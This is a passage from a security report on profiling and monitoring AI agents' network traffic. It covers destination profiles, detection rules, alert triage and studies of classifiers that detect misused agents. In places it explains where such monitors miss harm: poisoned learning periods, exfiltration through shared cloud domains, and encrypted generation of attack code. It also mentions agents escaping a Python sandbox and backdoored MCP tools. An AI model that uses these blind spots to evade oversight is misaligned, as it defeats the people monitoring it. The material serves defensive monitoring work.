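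| Source | Where its 100 connections go | Entropy | RU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 60, 25 and 15 to three destinations | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| Research agent | 60 to one model provider, 40 to 40 different sites | 3.10 | 0.47 |
| Scanner | 100 to 100 different addresses | 6.64 | 1.00 |

The research agent is nearly halfway to the scanner's score, although it has only read 40 web pages. If it made 20 model calls and visited 80 different sites, its RU would be 0.87. A defender might leave out the model calls, since every agent makes them. The research agent's RU would then be exactly 1, the same as the scanner's, because its other 40 connections all go to different sites. A sharp rise in RU is a good reason to investigate an ordinary server, but an agent's RU may rise only because the user asked it to compare hotels.

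Xu and colleagues also looked at the average number of packets and bytes in each connection, which can help to tell a research agent from a scanner. A research agent usually receives a whole page from each site, while many of a scanner's attempts fail after a few packets.

The score also depends on how the defender counts destinations. If the coding agent's model provider spread its 60 calls evenly over four addresses, RU would rise from 0.20 to 0.38 even though the agent's behaviour had not changed. Counting domain names instead of addresses avoids this where the names are visible.

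A more serious limit is that RU does not reflect which destinations are contacted. A split of 60, 25 and 15 across three destinations gives an RU of 0.20 whether the third is a package index or an attacker's server. A useful profile therefore needs to include the destinations' names as well as the RU.

### A complete profile for one coding agent

The table below shows an example profile for a coding agent that maintains Python programs at an imaginary company. The profile combines declared and learned information. Its volumes and RU range are invented.

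| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent and every process it starts, on one development machine | Sensor on the machine |
| Version | Names and versions of the model, the agent software and its tools | Company records |
| Kind of task | Fixing and updating Python programs | Task log |
| Fixed destinations | The domains for model calls, sign-in, updates and usage reports | Declared by the agent's maker |
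| Usual destinations | pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org and github.com | Learned, then checked by a person |
| Changing destinations | Documentation sites, through the page fetcher only | The task in hand |
| Ports and protocols | HTTPS on TCP port 443; SSH on port 22 to github.com only; DNS to the company's resolver only | Declared and learned |
| Volume | 30 to 60 connections per task; up to 300 kilobytes per model request; under 50 kilobytes sent to any documentation site | Learned |
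| Timing | Bursts of traffic during a task; only updates between tasks | Learned |
| Spread of destinations | RU between 0.15 and 0.35 | Learned |
| Learning period | 1 September to 30 November 2026 | Company policy |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the version changes | Company policy |

Much of the profile's value comes from reading the fields together. A 300-kilobyte upload to the model provider is routine, but one to a documentation site is odd. SSH is normal only with the code host. Separate lists of permitted ports and destinations would not capture either distinction.

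Li and colleagues found that bursts of traffic tend to come near the start of each step of an agent's work, and that steps with different aims produce different traffic. A defender with access to the agent's task log could therefore make the timing field more detailed by keeping separate expectations for reading documentation, installing packages and pushing code.

Howarth recommends at least 30 days of history for each kind of agent, and 60 to 90 days if its work varies over the business cycle. Otherwise, an agent that writes a report every month may look abnormal the first time it does so. These figures are a vendor's rule of thumb. More history won't always solve the problem, because a research agent can keep visiting new sites indefinitely, unlike a blood pressure monitor, whose full range of behaviour eventually appears in its history.

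Even with a good profile, the defender has to choose how far a connection must depart from it to justify an alert, and whether to use the learned destinations as an allow-list.

### Harmful traffic in the learning period

A learned profile is based on past behaviour, which is dangerous if something was already wrong. Lotto and colleagues warn that if an attacker controls a device while its traffic is being recorded, the device's profile can include the malicious connections.

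The same could happen to the coding agent. Suppose one of its packages already contains code that sends a little data to an outside server every day. Over a three-month learning period, the server would receive about 90 connections of similar size at similar times of day. It would probably look like one of the agent's most regular destinations, and the finished profile would list it as normal.

RU gives almost no protection here. If one of the coding agent's 100 connections went to that server instead of the package index, its score would rise only from 0.20 to 0.21.

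As a precaution, a company can build a profile on a newly installed machine, using tasks and packages it has checked, but a few test tasks won't show the variety of real work. It can also build a profile from real use, looking up every destination before accepting it and checking which program contacted it and for what task. Comparing machines also helps, because a server that only one of twenty similar agents contacts deserves attention. The comparison fails if all twenty have installed the same bad package.

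When an agent has no traffic history yet, Howarth suggests starting its profile from the documented list of services it has permission to use. The list is also a useful check on a profile learned from traffic, since any destination missing from the list needs an explanation.

### New models, tools and tasks

Even a clean profile becomes outdated, and agents change more often than most software. A new model may take more steps to finish the same task or use different sources. A new tool may connect to additional servers. For example, if an update moved Claude Code's web searches from Anthropic's servers to the user's machine, the defender would see new connections to a search engine even though the user's requests hadn't changed.

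A change of task can have the same effect without any update. If the coding agent spent a day comparing database products, its traffic could look like the research agent's, with an RU of 0.47 instead of 0.20. The old profile would describe this traffic poorly, and a separate one for research tasks would work better.

Canale and Soulis's reference data went out of date while they were writing the study. An earlier version of their catalogue lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic documents for its API. Microsoft's VS Code editor had also begun using a folder that they associated with a separate command-line agent, so the detector reported traces of a program that wasn't there. They conclude that such a catalogue needs constant maintenance, much like an antivirus program's list of known threats.

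Recording version numbers makes such changes easier to interpret. If new destinations appear on the day of an update, the update is a likely cause, though a compromised update would look the same. An expiry date also helps. MUD profiles have a set lifetime, after which the manager should look for a new copy. If it can't get one, it can keep using the old profile for a while but should eventually log the failure.

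Letting the profile update itself continuously makes the contamination problem worse, because a harmful connection that nobody notices will gradually become part of what is normal. Freezing the profile avoids that but produces more false alarms as the agent changes. For MUD, Lear and colleagues recommend that an administrator approve any change to a profile. A company could apply that rule to new destinations and let the expected volumes and timing adjust automatically within limits. The reviewer should be able to keep up with a coding agent that uses the same few services every week, but a research agent that visits 40 new sites in a single task would require 40 decisions, most of them about sites the agent will never visit again.

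## How a connection is judged satisfactory, unresolved or suspicious

A behaviour profile describes what a defender expects, but the defender still has to decide what to do about each connection. The decision often has to be quick, because the agent can't continue until its page or package arrives. Most connections are easy to judge, so it makes sense to start with simple lookups and save the slower, less certain methods for the rest.

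### The order of checks

1. The monitor looks up the address and domain in lists of known-bad destinations. A match makes the connection suspicious, and the monitor blocks it.
2. The monitor checks whether the destination is on the list of permitted ones.
3. It compares the rest of the connection with the agent's profile, including the program, port, protocol and volume. If the destination is permitted and everything else fits, the monitor treats the connection as satisfactory and allows it.
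4. Every connection that is still undecided gets a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
5. The monitor allows and records connections with low scores, and blocks those with high scores. Connections in between are unresolved. The monitor can hold them until a person approves them, or let them through for an analyst to investigate afterwards.

The known-bad check comes first because permitted entries are often broad. A company might permit every site under a hosting provider's domain, and one of those sites might distribute malware. Anthropic uses a similar order in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of routine permission prompts. Rules that forbid an action or require approval for it apply before the classifier reviews it. A company can also specify which domains the classifier should treat as trusted.

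The monitor can record the destination, port and program when a connection opens, but it can measure how much data the agent sends only as the transfer proceeds. A connection that looked satisfactory at first may need to be judged again after the first 50 megabytes.

### A fixed rule for new domains

Elastic, a company that makes security monitoring software, publishes detection rules for its customers. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) covers AI tools on Macs. It raises an alert when a connection meets three conditions:

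- The program that opened it has one of 38 listed names, such as claude, codex, cursor or npx (a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages).
- The domain isn't on a list of just over 100 exclusions, which covers model providers, code hosts, package indexes and large cloud services.
- None of the listed programs has contacted the domain in the past seven days.

The rule can catch an agent that connects to an attacker's server because of prompt injection or a malicious plug-in, even if nobody has reported that server.

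A lot of innocent activity also triggers the rule. Elastic's examples include a vendor moving to a new domain, a package manager fetching a dependency, a developer trying out a new tool, and a plug-in contacting the service it was built for. Ordinary web reading would trigger it too. The research agent in the previous section, which visited 40 different sites for one task, could cause dozens of alerts if it ran on a Mac under one of the listed names. Elastic labels the rule's noise as "medium".

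The rule's seven-day window is also short. Elastic's *New terms rules*, a guide to this type of rule, warns that windows of one to seven days may produce more false positives, and its examples use 14 and 30 days. If an agent consults the same manual every two weeks, the manual will look new each time. The rule also tracks domains across all the monitored Macs together. This reduces the number of alerts, but the first alert about a domain may be the only one, so an analyst can't safely wait for another before investigating.

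Maintainers usually fix a noisy rule by adding exclusions. Between versions 5 and 7, Elastic added seven entries to its list, including the research site arxiv.org and the servers that connect agents to Slack and Notion, and removed none. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. SigmaHQ's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The study estimates that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. Each exclusion may have been reasonable at the time, but no one was responsible for removing it later. Giving exclusions an expiry date, like the one in the coding agent's profile, would at least force someone to review them.

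Elastic's exclusions also include shared destinations such as Amazon's cloud domains. The rule raises no alert for traffic to any customer using those domains, so a defender needs the profile's volume limits to cover that traffic.

### A query for unusual ports

*A365 AI Agents* is a published query for Microsoft's security tools that searches for agents sending HTTP requests to ports other than 443. According to its description, uncommon ports can indicate unauthorised communication or an attempt to get around security controls.

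The query reads an inventory of the agents that a company has registered with Microsoft's Agent 365, including Microsoft's record of how each one is configured. It doesn't examine network traffic. From the latest entry for each agent, it lists the server addresses that have a port number other than 443, along with the agent's owner and creator.

This lets a company find a questionable address before the agent has used it. But the query can't find an address that the model chooses while working, so it is of little use for a coding agent with a shell. It ignores addresses with no port number, even unencrypted ones that would use port 80 by default. Microsoft has a separate query for those. It also leaves out agents with only one action trigger, probably by mistake, so a company should correct that before relying on the results.

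Microsoft (2026) says that risky request settings are often unintentional. Someone building an agent might copy a sample request or test a server inside the company. Internal proxies and test servers commonly use port 8080. The page with the query suggests filters for several harmless cases, but these match the names of running programs, so they don't fit an inventory of settings.

A defender can apply the same idea to flow records and flag any outside connection that isn't on port 443. For a coding agent, this would flag every name lookup and any code push over SSH, but the profile in the previous section already permits both. The remaining alerts should be few and worth reading, so the rule takes little effort to keep, even though most harmful connections probably use port 443 too.

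### Scoring an address that nobody has seen before

Akamai's method, which Sakazi and Gilvarg describe, measures how unusual a connection to a new address is, whereas fixed rules can only give a yes-or-no result. The method uses the source process, the destination port, the network owner and the location.

Akamai's method first groups similar values, so the usual ports of two database products both become "SQL server". It then applies Word2Vec, an algorithm developed for language that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The method treats the facts about a connection like the words in a sentence, so addresses that programs use in similar ways get similar numbers.

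The numbers then go into an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. After training on normal traffic, it rebuilds familiar combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. The method flags the connection if the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, exceeds a set threshold.

On the day one customer's network contacted 462 new addresses, the method flagged one of them, and an investigation confirmed that it was part of an attack. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because Akamai already knew about the attack. The article also gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and it doesn't mention whether anyone checked the other 461 addresses.

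One advantage for agents is that a new address isn't automatically strange. The page fetcher's connection to port 443 on Amazon's network looks much like its last hundred connections, whereas Elastic's rule could raise an alert about the new domain. But a harmful server on the same network could look just as ordinary. Akamai's example came from company servers, whose normal behaviour is probably much more regular than an agent's.

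### Combining signs into a probability

A reconstruction error ranks connections, but it isn't a probability of harm. Likelihood ratios are one way to estimate that probability. A likelihood ratio compares how common a sign is among harmful connections with how common it is among harmless ones. If 60% of harmful connections go to a new destination but only 3% of harmless ones do, the ratio for that sign is 60 / 3 = 20.

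The defender starts with the prior odds, which are the odds of harm before looking at any signs, and multiplies them by the ratio for each sign. The numbers below are invented.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| New destination | 20 | 1 to 500 | 0.2% |
| Unusual port | 10 | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Upload far above the profile's limit | 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

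A new destination and an unusual port together multiply the odds of harm by 200, but the probability of harm is still only about 2%. Raising it to 50% takes a third strong sign.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent among harmless connections and also among harmful ones. In each group, a new destination must be no more likely than a familiar one to use an unusual port. This assumption is often false. A tool that a developer has just installed may contact a new server on an unusual port, so both signs appear together for one innocent reason.

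Suppose unusual ports appear in 20% of harmful connections and 2% of harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 10 in the table. But suppose they appear in 10% of harmless connections to new destinations. Once the defender knows the destination is new, the port's ratio is only 20 / 10 = 2. The combined ratio falls from 200 to 40, and the probability of harm falls from 2% to 0.4%.

The ratios also depend on the agent. If 40% of a research agent's harmless connections go to new sites, its ratio for a new destination is 60 / 40 = 1.5, compared with 20 for the coding agent. A new destination is then almost useless as a warning sign, and a defender who kept using the coding agent's ratio would greatly overestimate the danger.

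Some evidence suggests that rarity is unreliable even without agents. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested several ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. Putting the rarest kinds of alert first was not significantly better than chance. It worked almost perfectly on some datasets, but on others it put nearly all the real attacks at the bottom, probably because those attacks caused many identical alerts. The study measured the rarity of alerts, not destinations, so its result may not carry over exactly.

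### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 connections, of which 100 are harmful. Li and colleagues measured an average of about 40 connections per run for programming and data analysis, so at that rate the connections would come from about 25,000 runs. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the harmful connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
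- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 = about 1,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 90 / 1,090 = about 8%

The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless connections, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber its correct alarms by 11 to 1. The next table shows what happens if the detector improves.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
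|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Catching every harmful connection hardly helps. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument for computer security in general. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless entries, only two thirds of its alarms would be right. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve such a low false-alarm rate while still catching most intrusions, and thought that people would soon ignore a system that was usually wrong.

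*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the problem as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts stop paying attention because so few alerts matter. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for attacks. Dhananjeyan and U report that the study found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of them from true attacks.

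Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Many alerts about agents will be like this. When Elastic's rule flags Claude Code for contacting a new domain, the domain usually is new, but that alone doesn't mean the connection is harmful.

### When to block, hold or investigate

If the company in the example automatically blocked every connection that raised an alarm, it would stop 90 harmful connections and break about 1,000 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful connection does more than 11 times as much damage as an unnecessary block. If a connection has a 2% probability of being harmful, the damage must be about 50 times as great to justify blocking it. A leaked customer database could easily do thousands of times more damage than a failed upload, so a defender can reasonably block a large, unexplained upload on fairly weak evidence. The likely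 harm from a small request to a public documentation site is much lower, so a defender might allow it and keep a record.

An unnecessary block may also be less disruptive for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent can look for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as risky. Claude then tries a different approach, and repeated blocks eventually trigger a prompt asking the user for permission. The new approach may involve new destinations, though, which the monitor also has to judge.

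Holding a connection for approval works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The second rate may be low partly because most requests are fine. But if a monitor holds 1,090 connections to find 90 harmful ones, users will probably approve many carelessly. It should hold only a few, and show the user which task led to each connection and what is unusual about it.

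Investigation is more reliable but slow. For alerts from its new-domain rule, Elastic advises analysts to check whether the domain was registered recently, whether other machines contact it, and which plug-in or user request caused the connection. Elastic also advises them to look for recent changes to the AI tool's settings and for files the tool created at about the same time. At ten minutes per alarm, the 1,090 alarms in the example would take more than 180 hours.

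### Judging the whole task

A defender can reduce this work by grouping connections by task, but the result depends on the grouping method. Suppose the 100 harmful connections come from 20 of the 25,000 tasks, five in each. If the monitor flags every task with at least one alarm, it will flag nearly all 20 harmful tasks and about 980 harmless ones. Only 2% of the flagged tasks are harmful, a lower share than before, because each harmless task has 40 connections, any of which can set off a false alarm.

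If the monitor flags only tasks with at least two alarms, it still finds nearly all 20 harmful tasks, since each has five harmful connections. But if false alarms occur independently, only about 19 harmless tasks will have two or more. About half of the flagged tasks are then harmful, and the analysts have 39 cases to review instead of 1,090.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. If a few research tasks visit many new sites, all 1,000 false alarms could come from 50 tasks, and the share of flagged tasks that are harmful would fall to 29%. The two-alarm rule also misses any task with only one harmful connection, so a single very strong sign, such as a match with a known-bad destination, should be enough to flag a task.

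It may be better to count different kinds of alert. Forty alerts about new domains can have one innocent explanation, but a new domain, an unusual port and a large upload in the same task are harder to explain. In tests by Uetz and colleagues, the best single way to rank alerts was by how many different kinds had occurred on the same machine, or from the same source address, within about an hour. Combining this count with other signs, including the severity of the alerts and how many came close together, gave better results.

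In their hardest dataset, only 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. The combined method ranked 43 of the 44 in the top 10%, compared with about 29 for a ranking by severity alone, but about 95% of the alerts in that top 10% were still false. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. Roelofs et al. (2024) report a much stronger result from a real company with more than 50,000 employees, where a model that combined weak alerts found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. Neither study grouped alerts by an agent's task, which should be more precise than grouping by machine when several agents share one.

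Grouping is less useful for immediate blocking. Uetz and colleagues' best method scores each alert using the alerts before and after it, which can delay the result by half an hour. When they used only earlier alerts, the average ranking score fell from 0.92 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An upload can finish in seconds, so deciding whether to block it has to rely mainly on the connection itself and what the agent has already done in the task.

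## How well network traffic separates harmful from ordinary agent activity

The previous section's examples used invented detection rates. To measure real ones, researchers have to record agents doing both ordinary and harmful work, then check how often a classifier can tell the two apart. Li and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their 3,114 recorded agent runs.

### How the test worked

The runs cover 20 tasks in five groups, which the researchers call scenarios.

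| Scenario | Example task | Runs | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and data analysis | Fix a bug in a real code repository | 516 | 20,471 |
| General questions | Combine facts from several web searches | 1,014 | 88,814 |
| Scientific evidence | Check a claim against published papers | 853 | 42,975 |
| Operating applications | Use a test shopping site | 315 | 69,062 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Attack a deliberately vulnerable website | 416 | 55,095 |
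| Total | | 3,114 | 276,417 |

The researchers used five combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each run had its own virtual network, so no other program's traffic got mixed in.

Only the misuse runs count as malicious. Their three tasks were to attack the vulnerable website, write attack code, and break out of a restricted Python environment. The user asked for the harm in all three, so the test covers only one of the four causes of unwanted connections listed at the start. It does not cover prompt injection, compromised packages or unrequested actions.

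Li and colleagues then trained 13 existing classifiers to label runs as benign or malicious. Researchers, including some members of the same team, had designed these to recognise websites, applications or attacks in encrypted traffic from details such as the size, direction and timing of packets. Five classify each connection separately and combine the results to label the run. The other eight treat all the packets in a run as one sequence. The final test used 209 runs that were not in the training data, 189 benign and 20 malicious.

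### Why high accuracy hid so many misses

All 13 classifiers were more than 90% accurate, but seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Malicious runs were rare in the test set, so a program that called every run benign would be right 189 times out of 209, an accuracy of 90.4%.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Malicious runs found, of 20 | Benign runs flagged, of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every run benign | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
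| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC and NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion and TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

The counts in the table follow from the published rates. FlowLens found 20% of the malicious runs (a recall of 0.20) and raised no false alarms. Deep Fingerprinting found 85%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.011. Deep Fingerprinting found more than four times as many malicious runs as FlowLens, but its accuracy was only about five percentage points higher. AWF was exactly as accurate as a program that never raises an alarm.

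Of the 13, FlowLens is the closest to what a defender could do with ordinary flow records. For each connection, it uses the packet count, the total bytes, the duration and the typical gap between packets. The Zeek record shown earlier contains all of these except the gap. Deep Fingerprinting needs the directions of the first 5,000 packets in a run, in order, so a defender would have to record packets as well as connections.

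Classifiers seem to find more malicious runs when they judge the whole sequence of connections. Six of the eight that do so found at least ten malicious runs, while none of the five that judge connections separately found more than six. Part of the gap may come from majority voting, which three of those five used. They called a run malicious only if most of its connections looked malicious. An agent writing attack code probably makes mostly ordinary-looking model calls, so a few odd connections would be outvoted.

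The researchers picked the method of combining results that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of runs. When most runs are benign, choosing by accuracy favours a classifier that rarely raises an alarm. A defender would do better to decide how many false alarms the analysts can handle, then choose the method that finds the most malicious runs within that limit.

### Web attacks stand out, but malicious code doesn't

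The results also depended heavily on the kind of misuse. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the web attacks but none of the runs in which the agent wrote attack code or tried to break out of the Python environment. Each of these classifiers found only five or six malicious runs, so the test set must have contained only about six web attacks. The same classifiers would have had much higher recall on a test set with more web attacks.

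An agent attacking a website scans it and tries one input after another, which produces an unusual traffic pattern even when the requests are encrypted. But an agent writing malicious code sends prompts to its model and receives code just as it would for a harmless program, and encryption hides the text that would show the difference.

Harmful and ordinary agent traffic may still differ somewhat. Li and colleagues suggest that misused agents make more repeated attempts and model calls, and change strategy more often. Four of the whole-run classifiers (Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM) did relatively well on all three misuse tasks, so they evidently detected some difference in the traffic.

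The classifiers may have learned to recognise the particular tasks rather than signs of harm in general. The researchers divided the runs at random within each task, so every classifier was tested on the same three kinds of misuse it had trained on. The 3,114 runs also came from only 659 different exercises, so a classifier could have trained on another run of an exercise that appeared in its test. A harder and more realistic test would leave one kind of misuse out of the training data. Including authorised security testing among the benign tasks would also help, because a company's own testers produce traffic much like an attacker's.

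### How much the traffic shows about the task

Whether a connection is satisfactory depends on the task, so defenders would benefit from being able to tell from the traffic what kind of work an agent was doing. The classifiers Li and colleagues tested could do this only partly. Their accuracy in identifying which of the five scenarios the traffic came from ranged from 0.431 for the worst classifier to 0.727 for NetMamba. Always guessing the most common scenario would have scored 0.344.

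The most common mistake was confusing scientific evidence with general questions. Across all 13 classifiers, 35% of the evidence runs were labelled as general questions, and 23% of the general questions as evidence. This is unsurprising, since in both cases the agent searches, reads and writes an answer. The mistake is also fairly harmless for a defender, because the two kinds of work would have similar profiles.

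The researchers then retrained the eight whole-run classifiers on model calls alone, and average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. When they removed the model calls and kept everything else, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points. A destination profile would list all the model calls under one provider, but a defender could evidently learn a lot about the agent's work from their sizes and timing. The defender would first have to pick out the model calls, which is easiest to do by destination.

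Individual steps were much harder to recognise than whole tasks. The researchers divided the runs into steps, such as searching, fetching a page or installing a package, and sorted these into 47 groups. A language model wrote the labels, and the researchers checked a sample of 2,000. The best classifier assigned 46% of the steps to the right group. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers. The step at which a run turns harmful is probably of a rare kind, so an analyst would have a better chance of finding it in the agent's own log of its tool calls.

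### Hidden addresses and a small sample

Li and colleagues hid the source and destination IP addresses from the classifiers, which is the most important limit of their results for destination profiling. This was sensible because the web attacks in their experiment went to an isolated test server, and a classifier given that server's address might have learned to label all traffic to it malicious. As a result, the experiment measures how well patterns such as size, direction and timing reveal misuse, without testing whether a connection's destination does too.

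Adding destination data would probably help detect some harms more than others. An agent that attacks an outside website or sends data to an attacker has to contact a machine that may not fit its profile, but one that writes malicious code may contact only its usual model provider, so its destinations would match those of a normal coding run.

The malicious sample is also small. Finding 17 runs out of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 64% to 95%. Deep Fingerprinting's two false alarms in 189 runs are consistent with a false-alarm rate between 0.3% and 3.8%. The uncertainty in the false-alarm rate matters more, for the reasons given in the previous section. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, about 7% of Deep Fingerprinting's alarms would be correct at the measured rates. That share would be 22% at the low end of the false-alarm range and 2% at the high end. FlowLens raised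 no false alarms in the test, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.6%.

The controlled setting probably made the traffic easier to classify. The researchers knew exactly when each run began and ended, while on a developer's laptop the agent's packets are mixed with traffic from other programs. They ran the attacks in isolated containers and some ordinary tasks against simulated local services, so they warn that the timing may differ from real use. They also left out attack-code runs in which the model only refused, though a company might well want to know about those attempts.

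### Studies that include destinations

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure how much network destinations help detect harmful agent activity. The closest is *ShieldNet*, in which Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious code hidden inside an agent's tools. They added 29 kinds of attack to 139 real tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The altered tools still did their normal job, but one that gives the current time, for example, also collected settings from network equipment.

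The detector is a small language model that reads a list of network events. Each entry gives the time, addresses, ports, protocol and details such as the name in a DNS lookup. A proxy on the same machine decrypts web traffic and adds the requests to the list. The detector found more than 99% of the altered tools and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. It also recognised three kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training.

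General-purpose models did much worse with the same lists. GPT-6 Astra flagged 28% of the harmless tools and Claude Opus 5 flagged 27%. They often mistook the routine messages that machines use to find each other on a local network for an attacker's scan. The small detector had learned what normal traffic looked like in that environment, much as a behaviour profile would.

This is encouraging for profiling, but it doesn't show how much the destinations contributed. Yuan and colleagues gave the attackers random addresses that overlapped with those of harmless services, so that the detector couldn't memorise them. This sensible precaution also removed much of what a defender would normally learn by looking up an address. They also didn't run the detector with the destinations removed.

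Without decryption, the detector still had access to addresses, ports and DNS lookups, but it flagged 90% of the harmless tools because it could no longer distinguish an agent's normal encrypted requests from exfiltration. This suggests that destinations are often not enough without the content. However, about 95% of the examples in this dataset are malicious, whereas most tools in real use are harmless, and this imbalance may have made the detector flag too many unclear cases. It also distorts the scores. An older detection system that flagged every tool still scored 0.974 out of 1 on F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

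The evidence is better that destinations help show whether a program is an agent, which is an easier question than whether an agent's activity is harmful. Canale and Soulis could separate agents from identical-looking scripts only by identifying the remote service. To learn whether destinations also help detect harmful activity, researchers could test the same classifiers with timing and size alone, with destinations alone, and with both. The attacks would need to use realistic outside destinations, including some that harmless agents also visit.

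### Telling which agent someone is using

Encrypted traffic can also show which agent a person is using. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* tested this with a system called AgentPrint. The agents were GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people build for particular purposes, such as drawing diagrams or finding research papers. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular GPTs and wrote about 150 prompts for each. An automated browser held the conversations while another program recorded the encrypted packets, producing 7,311 usable recordings.

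AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction per slice. A neural network learns the patterns in these counts. For example, an image generator typically sends a short text reply, pauses, and then transfers a lot of data at once. The table shows AgentPrint's F1 scores, averaged over the agents.

| Traffic observed | Only the 50 known agents | Unknown agents included |
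|---|---|---|
| The connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All connections during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

AgentPrint could also tell what an agent was doing, such as generating an image or calling an outside service, with an F1 score of about 0.9. (The paper gives both 0.889 and 0.924.)

These results show that timing and size can help distinguish agents that connect to the same destination. All 50 agents run on OpenAI's servers, so a log of destinations would show a connection to ChatGPT every time and couldn't separate the diagram maker from the research assistant. Scores also rose when AgentPrint had access to other connections, largely because some agents send their users to outside websites in distinctive ways.

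The results may not carry over to an agent on a company's own machine. AgentPrint analyzes the traffic between a person's browser and ChatGPT, but it doesn't capture traffic from the agent's tools, which run on OpenAI's side. It also assumes that the person uses one agent at a time and does nothing else online. The test with unknown agents included only 428 recordings from 166 agents, although more than 755,000 GPTs existed in October 2024. The scores would probably be lower with a more realistic share of unknown agents.

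### The privacy cost

A company could use this ability to find unapproved agents without reading anyone's prompts. But anyone else who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi network, could use it to learn about the user. For example, someone who keeps opening an agent for diagnosing diseases may be a doctor or may be ill.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes an attempt to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. For 3,306 simulated users in jobs where language models are especially helpful, the right occupational group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. With all 923 occupations included, the rate fell to 58.9%.

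For 49 real people the figure was 69.1%, but always naming the three most common groups (managers, technologists, and clerks and service workers) would have been right for 33 of them, or 67%. The top guess is more informative because it was correct 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager". The researchers asked these people which agents they would use and simulated AgentPrint's errors, so they never tested the whole method on real users' traffic.

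The researchers had a language model rate 12,432 popular GPTs by what their use would suggest about a person. It rated 3,184 as directly revealing occupation, 159 religious belief, 110 health status and 25 political orientation. The last three are more sensitive than occupation, and although few agents reveal them, an observer interested in one of them would only need to watch for the relevant agents.

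Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) show in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* that even part of an agent system's traffic can reveal its task. They recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including medical questions and contract analysis. A classifier given only one agent's encrypted model calls identified the task 66.5% of the time when the agents communicated directly with each other, and 78% of the time when a central planner coordinated them. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

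Those figures come from a laboratory in which every agent used the same small model on a local server. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier was tested on teams organised differently from those it was trained on. An outside observer would often face this problem, because they wouldn't know how a company had arranged its agents. The company itself could retrain its classifier after each change.

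Model providers can reduce the risk to users by sending words in batches and padding packets to standard sizes, and some already do. These measures also leave a company's security team with less evidence, so monitoring based on packet patterns could get worse whenever a provider improves its privacy protection. Monitoring based on destinations would be largely unaffected.

Destination records can also compromise privacy, since a list of the medical sites a research agent visited may reveal what its user asked. But a company can keep them without storing the timing and size of every packet. A company that wants to use packet patterns could calculate a score for each run, then delete the packet data unless the run is under investigation. This would limit what an intruder or a curious colleague could later learn about the staff.

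## How allow-lists are written and enforced

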